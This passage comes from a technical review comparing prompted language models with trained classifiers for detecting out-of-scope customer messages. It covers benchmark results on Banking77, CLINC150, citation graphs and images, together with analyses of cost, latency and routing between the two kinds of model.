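where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the examples' distances from the cluster's centre. A message is out of scope if it lies outside every cluster.

The next table gives the F1 for out-of-scope messages on Banking77. It includes a detector that flags every message, because such a detector scores well when most of the test messages are out of scope.

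| Detector | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 55% | 34% | 22% |
| UniNL | 93% | 81% | 73% |
| Multi-cluster boundaries (2026) | 94% | 88% | 86% |
| Flagging everything, withheld intents only | 86% | 67% | 40% |
| DROID (2025), with CLINC150 queries added | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| Flagging everything, with CLINC150 queries added | 90% | 78% | 63% |

The added CLINC150 queries make DROID's test easier. With 75% of intents known, UniNL's F1 would have risen from 73% to 87% if its test had included the same queries and it had detected 95% of them, even with no improvement on banking messages. That would close most of the gap to DROID's 91%.

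Two more choices may have helped DROID. One of its encoders did best on Banking77 after being adapted to text from CLINC150, the source of the added queries. The validation set also includes 221 unrelated questions as negative examples, although Rashwan and colleagues say they tuned the threshold only on in-scope data.

The multi-cluster detector has a different weakness, which is that it labels known intents poorly. Its F1 for rejection was high, with the boundary width $\lambda$ set using some out-of-scope samples. But with 75% of intents known, its average F1 on them was 70%, compared with 86% for DA-ADB, an earlier detector with one boundary per intent, and its overall accuracy was 78%, compared with 81%. Rejection and labelling are separate stages, so the bank could keep the rejection rule and use a better classifier for the labels.

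Neither paper's lead over older detectors is certain. Both papers report results for the same seven baselines, and 41 of the 42 scores on Banking77 match to two decimal places. Their test sets differ, so this would be very unlikely if each paper had run the baselines on its own test set. At least one probably took the scores from earlier work and compared them with a new method tested on different data.

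Scores for the same trained detector can also vary widely between papers. KNN-CL's F1 for out-of-scope messages on Banking77 is 13 to 20 points higher in Wang and colleagues' results than in these two papers, depending on how many intents are known. Whether a prompted model beats this baseline could therefore depend on which paper's score is used.

### Why the results disagree

Whether prompting beats a trained detector can depend on the choice of language model. Arora and colleagues used the same prompting method for all seven of their models, yet average recall ranged from 25% for Claude Instant v1 to 64% for Mistral Large. Three models had higher average recall than the better version of SetFit, and four had lower. Newer or larger models were not always better. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 46% recall, while the smaller Claude 3 Haiku averaged 60%.

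Recall also depends on the kind of out-of-scope message. With half the intents withheld, ChatGPT's recall was 22% on Banking77 and 37% on CLINC150, even though CLINC150's label list was about twice as long. CLINC150's intents cover ten domains, so fewer of the withheld ones closely resemble a known label. Claude Haiku 4.5's 86% and ChatGPT's 22% come from different tests, so we can't tell from the published numbers how much of the gap is due to the model and how much to the test.

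Trained detectors perform worse with less training data. LUNAR's average AUROC in *AD-LLM* was 0.82 with the full training sets but 0.62 with small ones. Adding texts written by GPT-4o to the small sets raised it to 0.73. In Rodrigues and Vas's tests, a nearest-neighbour classifier's overall accuracy on CLINC150 fell from 75% to 64% when given only five examples per intent. DROID's F1 for out-of-scope messages on Banking77 fell by only three to five points with a fifth of the labels, though it still had artificial negatives and an encoder adapted to similar text.

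Examples also show conventions that label names leave out. On ATIS, a set of airline queries without a separate out-of-scope test, RoBERTa labelled 95.9% of queries correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 84.1% correctly. Rodrigues and Vas attribute part of the gap to combined labels such as "flight+airfare", for which Claude often returned a sensible combination that was not the official one. A detector that has not learned such conventions will also have trouble judging whether an input falls just outside a label.

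Finally, the systems reject inputs at different rates. Adjusting for this leaves UniNL far ahead of ChatGPT but could remove Claude's lead over RoBERTa. A fairer comparison would test a recent language model and a recent trained detector on the same withheld banking intents, set both thresholds on the same in-scope messages, and report recall at false alarm rates of 1% and 5%. No such comparison seems to have been published.

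### Do trained detectors measure the wrong thing?

All these comparisons assume that the trained detector's score is a reasonable measure of whether a message is out of scope. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They criticize any detector built on a classifier trained only on the known classes, though most of their experiments use images.

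Distance-based detectors measure how far an input's vector is from those of the training examples. But a classifier only has to learn features that separate its known classes from each other, and these features may not separate new classes from the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, their vectors overlapped almost completely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

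To find out how much of this error a better formula could remove, they trained a linear classifier on vectors from both known and unknown images. This "oracle" has information that a real detector lacks, so they treated its error as a lower limit for any method using those vectors. Even for the largest model they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, that error was above 5% on a difficult set of new classes.

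The vectors contained much of the useful information, but it was mixed with irrelevant features. Detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten points on average when the unknown images were used to choose which directions in the vector space to keep. But the directions that helped with one set of unknown images made results worse on others, so they cannot be chosen in advance.

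Detectors based on a classifier's probabilities also measure uncertainty about which known label is right, rather than whether any of them is. A photograph of two known objects can have an uncertain label and still be in scope. When Li and colleagues tested how well these detectors distinguish such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The detectors can also miss a new kind of input if it has strong features of a known class. RoBERTa, for example, confidently assigned "bill due" queries to "bill balance".

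One example with text uses BART, a 2020 language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the threshold on its uncertainty scores was set to accept 95% of in-scope pairs, it also accepted more than 95% of pairs from the SNLI dataset and more than 92% from QNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so a detector that checks whether inputs fit those labels should accept its pairs. The QNLI result is the more relevant failure because the task there is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

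Modelling the training data's density does not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is out of scope depend on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{out of scope})}{p(x\mid\text{in scope})},$$

and the density gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with in-scope values from a normal distribution around 0 and out-of-scope values from one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the in-scope data treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although −2 is almost certainly in scope. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. Simply treating larger values as more suspicious gives 0.92, the best possible here. The likelihood ratio between a base model and its fine-tuned copy comes closer to the right quantity, because the base model stands in for the missing numerator.

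Adding an "unknown" class fixes the mismatch in principle, but only for unknowns like those in training. In one experiment, a classifier trained with cups and skyscrapers as its unknown examples recognised bottles and cans as unknown. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which resembled porcupines, one of its known classes. CLINC150 favoured RoBERTa in this respect, because the 250 unknown examples it trained on came from the same dataset as the test queries. A bank that trains a classifier on past unsupported requests can't be sure that future ones will resemble them.

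### Replies to the critique, and whether it applies to prompts

Some reported failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unknown" set included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper regards this as a separate problem and still accepts the critique of trained detectors, so its finding is a reason to check benchmarks rather than a defense of those detectors.

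A stronger reply is that detectors should have a different goal. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" and contrast finding new classes with the more recent aim of finding inputs on which a model will fail. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* makes the related argument that detectors should check a system while it runs. If the goal is to avoid wrong answers, flagging an ambiguous in-scope message can be useful, because the classifier may well choose the wrong label.

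This answers only part of the critique. A dog that the classifier labels a cat with high confidence is both a new class and a failure, so the uncertainty score misses it whether the goal is to detect new classes or failures. Still, the trained detectors' results on Banking77 show that an indirect measure can work well. UniNL detected 78% of messages from withheld intents, although its training included no information about those intents. The critique explains why such a score can fail without warning, but the size of the problem still has to be measured for each label set.

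Prompting avoids the central objection to trained detectors, because a language model has learned about far more than the known classes and can be asked directly whether any label fits. The IMDB result in *AD-LLM* probably shows this advantage. Detectors trained only on positive film reviews had to find the negative ones. Reviews can also be unusual in subject, length or style, and nothing in the training texts identified sentiment as the difference that mattered. The best detector scored 0.737, while GPT-4o scored 0.935 with a prompt that named the known category "Positive". On the two general news datasets, where the categories are topics and the embeddings probably already separate them well, the gap was at most about two points in either direction.

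The objection still applies if the bank uses the wrong score from the prompted model. Suppose a customer asks how much is in an account and how much is due on a bill. The model might give "check_balance" and "bill_balance" a probability of 0.5 each and "unknown" a probability of zero. One minus the top probability is then 0.5, which suggests the message is out of scope although both requests are in scope. The probability of "unknown" is the better score here because it reflects uncertainty about whether any known label fits, not about which one does.

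ChatGPT's recall of 22% shows that a model can be asked the right question and still answer poorly. A prompted model's performance also depends on how well the label descriptions match the bank's own definitions.

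## Testing on other kinds of shifted data: new label sets, noisy input, linked documents and images

The comparisons so far used a fixed label set and mostly short written texts. In practice, a bank adds services, and its customers may talk to the assistant over background noise. Other organisations need to sort long documents or images.

### A label set that changes after training

Rodrigues and Vas work with a voice platform on which each app has its own intents. To simulate adding a new app, they split CLINC150's 150 intents into two lists of 75. They trained RoBERTa on the first list only and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) whichever list applied, with no examples.

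| Model | Accuracy, first list | Accuracy, second list |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the first list | 96.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

RoBERTa scores zero because it has one output for each of the 75 intents in its training data and can't return a label from the second list. Claude wasn't trained on either list, so both were equally new to it. A prompted model can use a new label set as soon as someone writes it down, and its accuracy is only a few points below that of a classifier trained for the task.

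A bank with a new list of intents could also retrain its old classifier or use one that doesn't need retraining. RoBERTa would probably do about as well on the second list if it were retrained on CLINC150's 100 training queries per intent. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs only a few examples of each new intent and no retraining, but with five per intent it was far less accurate than Claude on CLINC150. The case for prompting is therefore strongest when the bank has few labelled messages.

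The experiment measures how well a model classifies messages under a new list of labels. It doesn't measure rejection, because every message fitted the list in use, and a model that never answered "unknown" could have had the same score. Under the first list, "unknown" is the right answer to a message from the second app, and RoBERTa with a confidence threshold might have rejected many of those messages.

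The same data could test whether a model rejects messages based on the list in its prompt or on a general idea of what assistants can do. A researcher would run every message once with each list, and the model should label it with one list and answer "unknown" with the other.

### Speech noise and other changes in form

A good detector should keep accepting in-scope messages under covariate shift, when only their form changes. To test one such change, Rodrigues and Vas turned 120 CLINC150 queries into synthetic speech, added white noise at several levels and transcribed the result with the speech recogniser Whisper. They then compared Claude with a classifier based on word counts at classifying the transcripts.

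| Noise level | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| 20 dB (speech much louder than noise) | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| 10 dB | 97.5% | 90.8% |
| 5 dB | 95.8% | 88.3% |
| 0 dB (equally loud) | 92.5% | 80.0% |

At the worst noise level, where Whisper's word error rate was 28.9%, Claude led the other classifier by 12.5 points. It already led by 5.8 points on clean speech, so noise widened the gap by only 6.7 points, or eight of the 120 utterances. Claude's errors rose from 2 to 9 and the other classifier's from 9 to 24. This is modest evidence that Claude copes better with transcription errors than a method that depends on exact words. The test did not include RoBERTa, the stronger trained classifier.

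Accuracy also doesn't separate wrong labels from wrong rejections. If all 120 queries were in scope, Claude's false alarm rate was at most 1.7% on clean speech and 7.5% at the worst noise level. The bank would need to know the actual rates. Suppose 1 message in 100 is out of scope and Claude catches 86% of those, as it did on CLINC150's written queries. If every error were a false alarm, about 34% of flags would be correct on clean speech and about 10% at the worst noise level.

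Paraphrasing noise-free input can cause the same problem. This happened with the Mahalanobis distance on Banking77, but that test did not cover a prompted model's own answers.

To test its prompt, the bank can take a few hundred in-scope messages, write a second version of each with transcription errors, dialect or different wording, and count how many answers change from a label to "unknown". Before counting, someone should check that the altered messages still contain the request. If noise has removed the word "balance" from a balance request, rejecting the message may be reasonable.

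*OODBench*, a test with images, comes closer to measuring wrong rejection. It uses photographs containing a common object that is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form, and asks models whether the object is there. Two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, helped select objects that matched their labels poorly. GPT-4o's (2024) recall fell from 95.7% on ordinary items to 71.0% on the hardest ones, which both CLIP and BLIP-2 had picked out. Some of the misses may have occurred because the object was hard to see, rather than because the model misjudged what the label covers.

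The benchmark also asks the reverse question, whether the image does *not* contain the object. Half of the questions take each form, so accuracy is the average of the two success rates. GPT-4o's accuracy on the hardest items was 65.1%. It wrongly denied that the object was there in 29% of the direct questions, which implies that it wrongly agreed that the object was absent in 41% of the reversed ones. For a label set, it seems safer to ask whether a label fits than whether it fails to fit.

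The wording of the questions also affects how much reasoning appears to help. Gemini's accuracy on the hardest items rose from 63.5% to 73.5% when *OODBench* told it to work step by step. By the same arithmetic, all of the gain came from the reversed questions. Gemini still missed about 35% of the objects when asked directly, so the instruction probably helped it more with the word "not" than with recognising unusual objects. GPT-4o's accuracy fell with the same instruction.

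### Documents in citation and similar networks

Research papers and encyclopedia articles are much longer than chat messages, and they link to each other through citations or hyperlinks. A trained detector can use these links, since a paper on an unknown topic tends to cite others on that topic. A zero-shot prompt normally contains only the document's text, without these links.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o mini (2024) the names of the known classes and told it to answer "none" if a document belonged to none of them. Each test had 500 documents from known classes and 500 from unknown ones. The trained detectors in the fourth column learned from 20 labelled documents per known class and from the links between documents.

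| Dataset | Known classes | GPT-4o mini: accuracy | Best detector trained on known classes: AUROC | Detector trained with GPT-4o mini's "none" answers: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (computer science papers) | 4 of 7 | 71.9% | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Citeseer (computer science papers) | 3 of 6 | 72.6% | 0.776 | 0.811 |
| PubMed (diabetes papers) | 2 of 3 | 84.1% | 0.663 | 0.899 |
| Wiki-CS (Wikipedia articles on computer science) | 4 of 10 | 74.7% | 0.892 | 0.901 |

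Accuracy here measures only how often a method tells known from unknown inputs, not whether it picks the right class. With equal numbers of each, it equals the AUROC of a detector that only accepts or rejects, so the columns are roughly comparable. GPT-4o mini easily beat the trained detectors on PubMed but lost on the other three datasets, even to the maximum softmax probability. It trailed that simple score by only two or three points on Citeseer and Wiki-CS, possibly because it doesn't give a graded score.

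The last column combines the two approaches. GPT-4o mini classified 200 random unlabelled documents, and the ones it labelled "none" served as examples of unknown documents for training a small network. On all four datasets, this network beat the best detector trained only on known classes. Xu and colleagues suggest that even wrong "none" labels can help, because those documents are often near the boundary between known and unknown.

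On Wiki-CS, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.901, but catching 95% of the unknown articles would mean wrongly flagging 77% of the known ones. The detector also had access to the whole network during training, including unlabelled documents from unknown classes. A bank using this method would first have to collect unlabelled messages, which would have no links between them.

The PubMed result is hard to reconcile with the same group's comparison of short and long prompts, described earlier. Xu and colleagues' short prompt in that comparison had almost the same wording, yet GPT-4o mini rejected only one of 200 PubMed papers with it. That behavior would give an accuracy of about 50% on a balanced test, not 84%. A different version of the model or different wording of the category names could explain the gap, but neither paper addresses it. Until someone repeats the test, the 84% is weak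 evidence of how well the prompt works on new documents.

Ma and colleagues report results that look worse for the larger GPT-4o (2024), with two classes withheld from each network. They conclude that the model alone is unsuitable for high-stakes uses. The last column shows the range of accuracy for telling known from unknown documents on a balanced test. The lower end applies if all in-scope errors are wrong rejections, and the upper end applies if they are all wrong labels.

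| Dataset | Out-of-scope recall | In-scope accuracy | Implied balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 58% | 72% | 65–79% |
| Citeseer | 48% | 47% | 48–74% |
| Wiki-CS | 68% | 67% | 67–84% |
| DBLP (computer science papers) | 57% | 84% | 71–78% |

GPT-4o mini's results on the first three datasets all fall within these ranges, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. A model can reach 72% accuracy on a balanced test while missing over 40% of the unknown documents, as long as it raises few enough false alarms.

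Overlapping categories probably explain part of the difficulty. Citeseer has separate categories for artificial intelligence, machine learning and agents. If a split withholds machine learning but keeps artificial intelligence, a model can sensibly assign a machine learning paper to artificial intelligence, but the test counts this as an error. Trained detectors can learn the boundaries between categories from the dataset's examples and links.

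Ma and colleagues also trained a graph network on GPT-4o's rejections, after removing doubtful ones and creating artificial examples. Recall rose to 96% on Cora, 81% on Citeseer, 82% on Wiki-CS and 87% on DBLP, and in-scope accuracy was higher than GPT-4o's on every dataset except DBLP. Their comparison with older detectors on DBLP is less reliable because the tests can't have been the same. The reported accuracies imply that about 34% of the test was in scope for GPT-4o and the new method, but 62% for the older detectors.

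### Images and long lists of classes

Detectors for images often use CLIP, a model that turns images and label names into vectors and measures how well they match. In *Beyond Retraining*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a detector built on CLIP with GPT-4o. They asked GPT-4o whether the main object in an image belonged to one of the listed categories and told it to reply "unknown" if it didn't. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and accuracy on unknown images.

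| Images | Known classes | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | CLIP detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, photographs of everyday objects | 25 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 89.5 |
| Flowers102, photographs of flowers | 65 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 70.2 |
| DomainNet, clip art | 100 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 83.2 |

GPT-4o matched the specialised detector on 25 classes of household objects but fell far behind on 65 kinds of flower and 100 classes of clip art. Longer lists also made ChatGPT worse at rejecting banking messages. The three GPT-4o results don't isolate the effect of list length, because naming a flower species takes more specialised knowledge than naming a household object, and the clip art images are drawings. The CLIP detector did worse on the flowers than on the clip art, which had more classes, so the number of classes can't be the only cause. A better test would keep the same images and add classes to the list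 one group at a time.

The score doesn't show which kind of error GPT-4o made either. A model with 90% accuracy on known classes and 40% on unknown images would score 55, and so would one with the figures reversed. Li and colleagues matched GPT-4o's replies to the class names by text, so they may also have counted some correct but differently worded replies as errors.

The CLIP detector had an advantage because it used the unlabelled test images to set its threshold, while GPT-4o judged each image without seeing the others, as a bank's assistant has to do with a message. The detector scores each image by how evenly its probabilities are spread over the known labels, and treats a more even spread as a stronger sign of an unknown class. It then fits two bell curves to these scores, one for known and one for unknown classes, and puts the threshold midway between their centres after adjusting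 for skew. Setting the threshold this way was enough to raise a CLIP detector's average detection score on three datasets from 66.9, with a simple fixed rule, to 76.4.

A second step deals with unknown classes that resemble a particular known one. In Office-Home, CLIP assigned nearly all images of keyboards to "computer". It was so confident that a threshold on its uncertainty would miss most of them, much as RoBERTa missed "bill due" queries. For 53% of the unknown classes, CLIP gave more than half of the images the same known label. The detector finds directions that are common among the vectors of the most suspicious images and partly removes them from every image's vector, which reduced the share of such classes to 24%. The correction needs some clearly unknown images to learn from, so it may not help with the first unfamiliar request a system receives.

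### Inventing labels for the unknown

Language models can also help an image detector without looking at any images. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give GPT-3.5 Turbo the known class names and ask for other classes that look similar. They add these invented labels to CLIP's list and calculate

$$F(x)=\max_{c\,\in\,\text{known}}p(c\mid x)-\beta\max_{c\,\in\,\text{invented}}p(c\mid x),$$

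with $\beta=0.25$. The probabilities add up to one over both groups of labels, and the detector rejects an image if $F(x)$ is too low. The invented labels give an unknown image somewhere else to go, so it no longer has to match a known class. They don't need to be correct. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had suggested "submarine", and CLIP matched images of steam locomotives to it more closely than to any known class. "Submarine" is wrong, but the detector was right to reject the images.

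The benefit depends on how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Cao and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of known images and measured the share of unknown images that the detector also accepted, so lower is better. The first column gives results for the CLIP detector by Ming and colleagues, which uses only the names of the known classes.

| Test | Known names only | With invented labels | With the real unknown names |
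|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes against unrelated images | 42.8% | 30.1% | – |
| Small ImageNet sets with similar classes | 11.2% | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| Half the classes of birds, cars, food or pets against the other half | 68.7% | 60.5% | 40.0% |

Invented labels helped in all three tests but were far less effective than the real names of the unknown classes. On birds, cars, food and pets, the detector still accepted most unknown images. Invented labels can also cause false alarms if they mean nearly the same as a known class. Cao and colleagues removed exact duplicates, and in one test they also had to remove names too similar to the known ones.

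The method requires a language model with knowledge of the subject. It also assumes some idea of what the unknown images will be, because Cao and colleagues use a different prompt for each kind of test. When they used the prompt for unrelated images in every test, adding the invented labels still worked better in most cases than using the known names alone. *Reflexive Guidance* (2024) is a related method in which a vision-language model generates the additional concepts separately for each image.

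## Putting the detector to use: cost, speed and routing between a small classifier and a language model

A live system has to answer quickly and cheaply as well as correctly. Rodrigues and Vas timed 1,000 requests for each model in their comparison.

| Model | Median delay | 95th percentile | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, on a local machine | 2.4 ms | – | $0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), hosted | 981 ms | 1,787 ms | $0.25 |

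RoBERTa is about 400 times faster than Claude, whose median response time is almost twice the 500 ms that Rodrigues and Vas give as the limit for natural conversation. RoBERTa's listed cost of zero is for one additional request, and excludes the cost of the machine and the labelled training data.

The $0.25 per 1,000 requests looks too low for a long label list. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*), so $0.25 would pay for at most 250 input tokens per request. The names of CLINC150's 150 intents would probably take more than that. Describing 77 intents in 25 tokens each would alone cost about $1.90 per 1,000 requests.

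### Current prices and speeds

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists a newer model, released on 7 October 2026. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, it costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. These prices are a tenth of the older model's, but the same text counts as about 30% more tokens. The requests that cost $0.25 per 1,000 would therefore cost about $0.03 per 1,000.

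Haiku 5.5 reasons before answering by default, which adds delay and counts as output. About 430 reasoning tokens per request would cancel the saving. Willison reports that users can't switch reasoning off, but Anthropic marks it as "always on" only for two larger models. Both describe an effort setting that reduces it.

A prompted detector sends the same label list with every message, and reading that list from a cache costs a tenth of the normal input price. This favours putting the customer's message after the part of the prompt that stays the same. Batch processing halves the price but only suits work that can wait.

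Some hosted models now respond within the 500 ms limit. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed latencies of 0.35 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.41 seconds for Command A+. Even Flash-Lite takes about 150 times as long as RoBERTa. Anthropic calls Haiku 5.5 its fastest current model but gives no latency in seconds, so the bank would have to time it on its own prompt.

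### Routing step by step

The bank can run both models and use the slow one only where it is likely to help. Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an LLM*, set out the procedure for a system that recognises emotions in conversations:

1. The small classifier chooses a label and gives it a probability.
2. If the probability is at or above a threshold, the system returns that label.
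3. Otherwise, the system sends the message to the language model and returns its answer.
4. If the language model's reply is unusable, the system returns the classifier's label after all.

For out-of-scope detection, the language model's options must include "unknown". The last step is also worth reconsidering, because it gives a known label to a message the classifier was unsure about. A bank that worries about missing out-of-scope messages could ask the customer to rephrase instead.

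With GPT-4o mini (2024) as the language model, routing cost $61 to $85 per million messages, compared with $99 to $170 for sending every message to the language model and $10 for using the classifier alone. The combination scored higher than either model alone on all three datasets, though its lead over the language model on the smallest dataset could be due to chance. The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes. When Udayagiri and colleagues replaced their classifier with a stronger one, the results were mixed.

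With a threshold, the number of calls to the language model varies with the traffic. *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (2026) instead ranks a whole set of patents by one minus the top probability and routes a fixed fraction of them to the language model. This keeps the cost predictable, but the system needs the whole set before ranking, so the method suits an archive better than a chat.

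### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Arora and colleagues measure uncertainty with *Monte Carlo dropout*. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, normally only during training. They leave it on and run SetFit, their small classifier, $M$ times on each message. If the runs produce $k$ different labels, the message goes to the language model when

$$1<k<M/2.$$

(The paper has "or" between the two conditions, but every message would then meet at least one of them.) With $M=5$, the upper limit, which the paper adds for stability, means that only messages with exactly two different labels reach the language model. A message that gets a different label on every run stays with SetFit, although it seems the clearest case for using the language model.

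The table gives the results with 20 runs, using the version of SetFit trained with altered sentences.

| System | F1, all six datasets | F1 without OADP | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit | 0.658 | 0.698 | 0.03 s |
| SetFit with Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 0.697 | 0.740 | 1.29 s |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.736 | 0.760 | 2.35 s |
| SetFit with Mistral Large (2024) | 0.701 | 0.742 | 1.66 s |
| Mistral Large | 0.735 | 0.762 | 3.87 s |

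Arora and colleagues describe the hybrid as scoring within about 2 points of the language model at about half the delay. That figure excludes OADP, a set of forum questions that come from a different source than the training data. Including OADP widens the gap to 3 to 4 points. The paper reports only overall F1 for the hybrids, so it is unclear how much the routing reduces out-of-scope recall.

Much of the remaining delay comes from measuring uncertainty. If each SetFit run takes 0.03 seconds, 20 runs take 0.6 seconds, almost half of the hybrid's total with Haiku. The other 0.69 seconds is about 29% of Haiku's own delay, which suggests that the hybrid sent about that share of messages to Haiku. Running the 20 samples as one batch would remove most of the time added by the repeated runs.

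### Distance from the training data, and a warning about untrained models

UDRIL, a system by Zaera and colleagues, needs only one pass through the classifier. It uses DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and a clustering method that learns a set of representative vectors from the training messages. It then approximates each new message's vector using a few of these. A large error means the message is unlike the training data, so UDRIL sends it to Llama 3.1 8B (2024) with descriptions of the classifier's top three labels and an out-of-scope option.

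They tested three thresholds on BookData, a set of 6,492 real messages from their deployed booking assistant. The table gives the overall F1.

| Messages sent to Llama | Off-the-shelf Llama | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Few (error above 0.15) | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| More (above 0.10) | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| Many (above 0.05) | 0.790 | 0.853 |
| All | 0.748 | 0.850 |

Sending every message to the off-the-shelf Llama model, instead of only a few, lowered F1 from 0.831 to 0.748. The classifier was already good on this data, so Llama probably replaced many correct labels with wrong ones. On the three HINT3 datasets, where the classifiers had less training data, sending every message raised average F1 only from 0.607 to 0.623. How many messages to send therefore depends on how the two models compare on the bank's own messages.

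Fine-tuning raised Llama's out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70% and also removed this problem on BookData. The fine-tuned model did about equally well at every threshold, so the bank could choose the cheapest one.

Routing can also undo a classifier's rejections. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, BERT alone treats uncertain messages as out of scope, and its out-of-scope F1 on the TV dialogues was 49%. Sending uncertain messages to a language model instead lowered F1 to 28% with DeepSeek-R1 70B (2025) and 9% with Llama 3 70B (2024), because these models seldom rejected the messages most likely to be out of scope. BERT alone was not a better choice, since it labelled only 11% of in-scope messages correctly. On the hospital conversations, routing with a shortened label list cut the average delay to 55–57% of the language model's.

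### The messages that never reach the language model

A classifier that is confidently wrong never triggers a call. Let $b$ be the share of out-of-scope messages that the system routes, and $r$ the language model's recall on those messages. If the classifier never rejects a message itself, the recall of the whole system is

$$R=b\,r.$$

Even a perfect language model can't raise $R$ above $b$. Depending on the threshold, UDRIL routed 70% to 96% of out-of-scope messages to Llama on Curekart, 84% to 98% on SOFMattress and 79% to 98% on Powerplay11. At the strictest setting on Curekart, the other 30% got a known label without reaching Llama. The "bill due" queries that RoBERTa confidently labelled "bill balance" would also never reach the language model.

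The loss is likely to be larger when messages change. On OADP, SetFit scored 0.459 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.619, but the hybrid reached only 0.485. It closed 16% of the gap between the two models, compared with about two thirds on the other datasets. SetFit often gave the same wrong label on every run, or so many different labels that the upper limit blocked the call to the language model.

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, studied the effect with images. A small network classified each image and passed it to a larger one if its top probability was below 0.7. As they gradually degraded the images, accuracy on a ten-class dataset fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. The share of images passed to the larger network also fell, from 51% to between 34% and 39%, when it should have risen.

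They estimate that, with added noise, poor routing lost about 19 points of accuracy that the larger network could have recovered. That figure is uncertain because they report at most 58% accuracy for the combined system under noise, but 67% and 84% for the two networks alone at the mildest noise level. A system that routes better than chance, as theirs did by their own measure, should score between the two networks.

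### An example with 10,000 requests

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are out of scope. It uses RoBERTa's label when the classifier's confidence is high and sends the remaining messages to Claude Haiku 4.5. The example assumes that both models have the same error rates as on CLINC150, and it uses the measured delays and price.

Let $a$ be the share of in-scope messages that the system routes, and $f$ Claude's false alarm rate. With $N$ messages and an out-of-scope share of $\pi$,

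$$\text{routed}=N\big[(1-\pi)a+\pi b\big],\qquad \text{misses}=\pi N(1-br),\qquad \text{false alarms}=(1-\pi)N\,a f.$$

If the bank sets the threshold to route 10% of in-scope messages, it routes 990 of them. If it also routes 90 of the 100 out-of-scope messages, which is within UDRIL's range, the total is 1,080 calls, which cost $0.27. The average delay is $2.4+0.108\times981\approx108$ ms.

Claude catches 77 (85.6%) of the 90 out-of-scope messages routed to it. The system misses the other 13 and the 10 that never reached Claude. With a false alarm rate of 3.5%, Claude wrongly rejects about 35 of the 990 in-scope messages.

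The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, assuming that routing 2% of in-scope messages captures 77% of out-of-scope ones and that routing 30% captures 97%. These shares come from the earlier normal-distribution model of RoBERTa's scores, with the out-of-scope scores 1.4 times as spread out as the in-scope scores.

| System | Calls to Claude | Cost | Average delay | Misses | False alarms |
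|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 0 | $0 | 2 ms | 42 | 24 |
| Route 2% of in-scope messages | 275 | $0.07 | 29 ms | 34 | 7–198 |
| Route 10% | 1,080 | $0.27 | 108 ms | 23 | 35–348 |
| Route 30% | 3,067 | $0.77 | 303 ms | 17 | 104–348 |
| Claude alone | 10,000 | $2.50 | 981 ms | 14 | 348 |

The lower figure for false alarms assumes that Claude is equally likely to reject any in-scope message. But messages that are hard for RoBERTa may also be hard for Claude, so the higher figure assumes that as many of Claude's 348 false alarms as possible are on routed messages. In the 10% row, 69% of flags are correct under the first assumption and 18% under the second. The bank can find out which assumption is closer to the truth by checking Claude's answers on a few hundred routed messages.

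Misses could also be higher than the table shows, because the formula assumes Claude's recall is the same on routed messages as on all out-of-scope messages.

The average delay is also misleading. In the 10% row, most customers get an answer in a few milliseconds, but about one in nine waits roughly a second, so the 95th percentile is still about a second. To bring it under 500 ms with this model, the bank would have to route fewer than 5% of its messages.

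The cost of calling Claude hardly matters at this scale. One unnecessary transfer to a human agent probably costs more than all 10,000 calls, so the bank should choose what share of inputs to send to Claude mainly by the effect on delay and errors.

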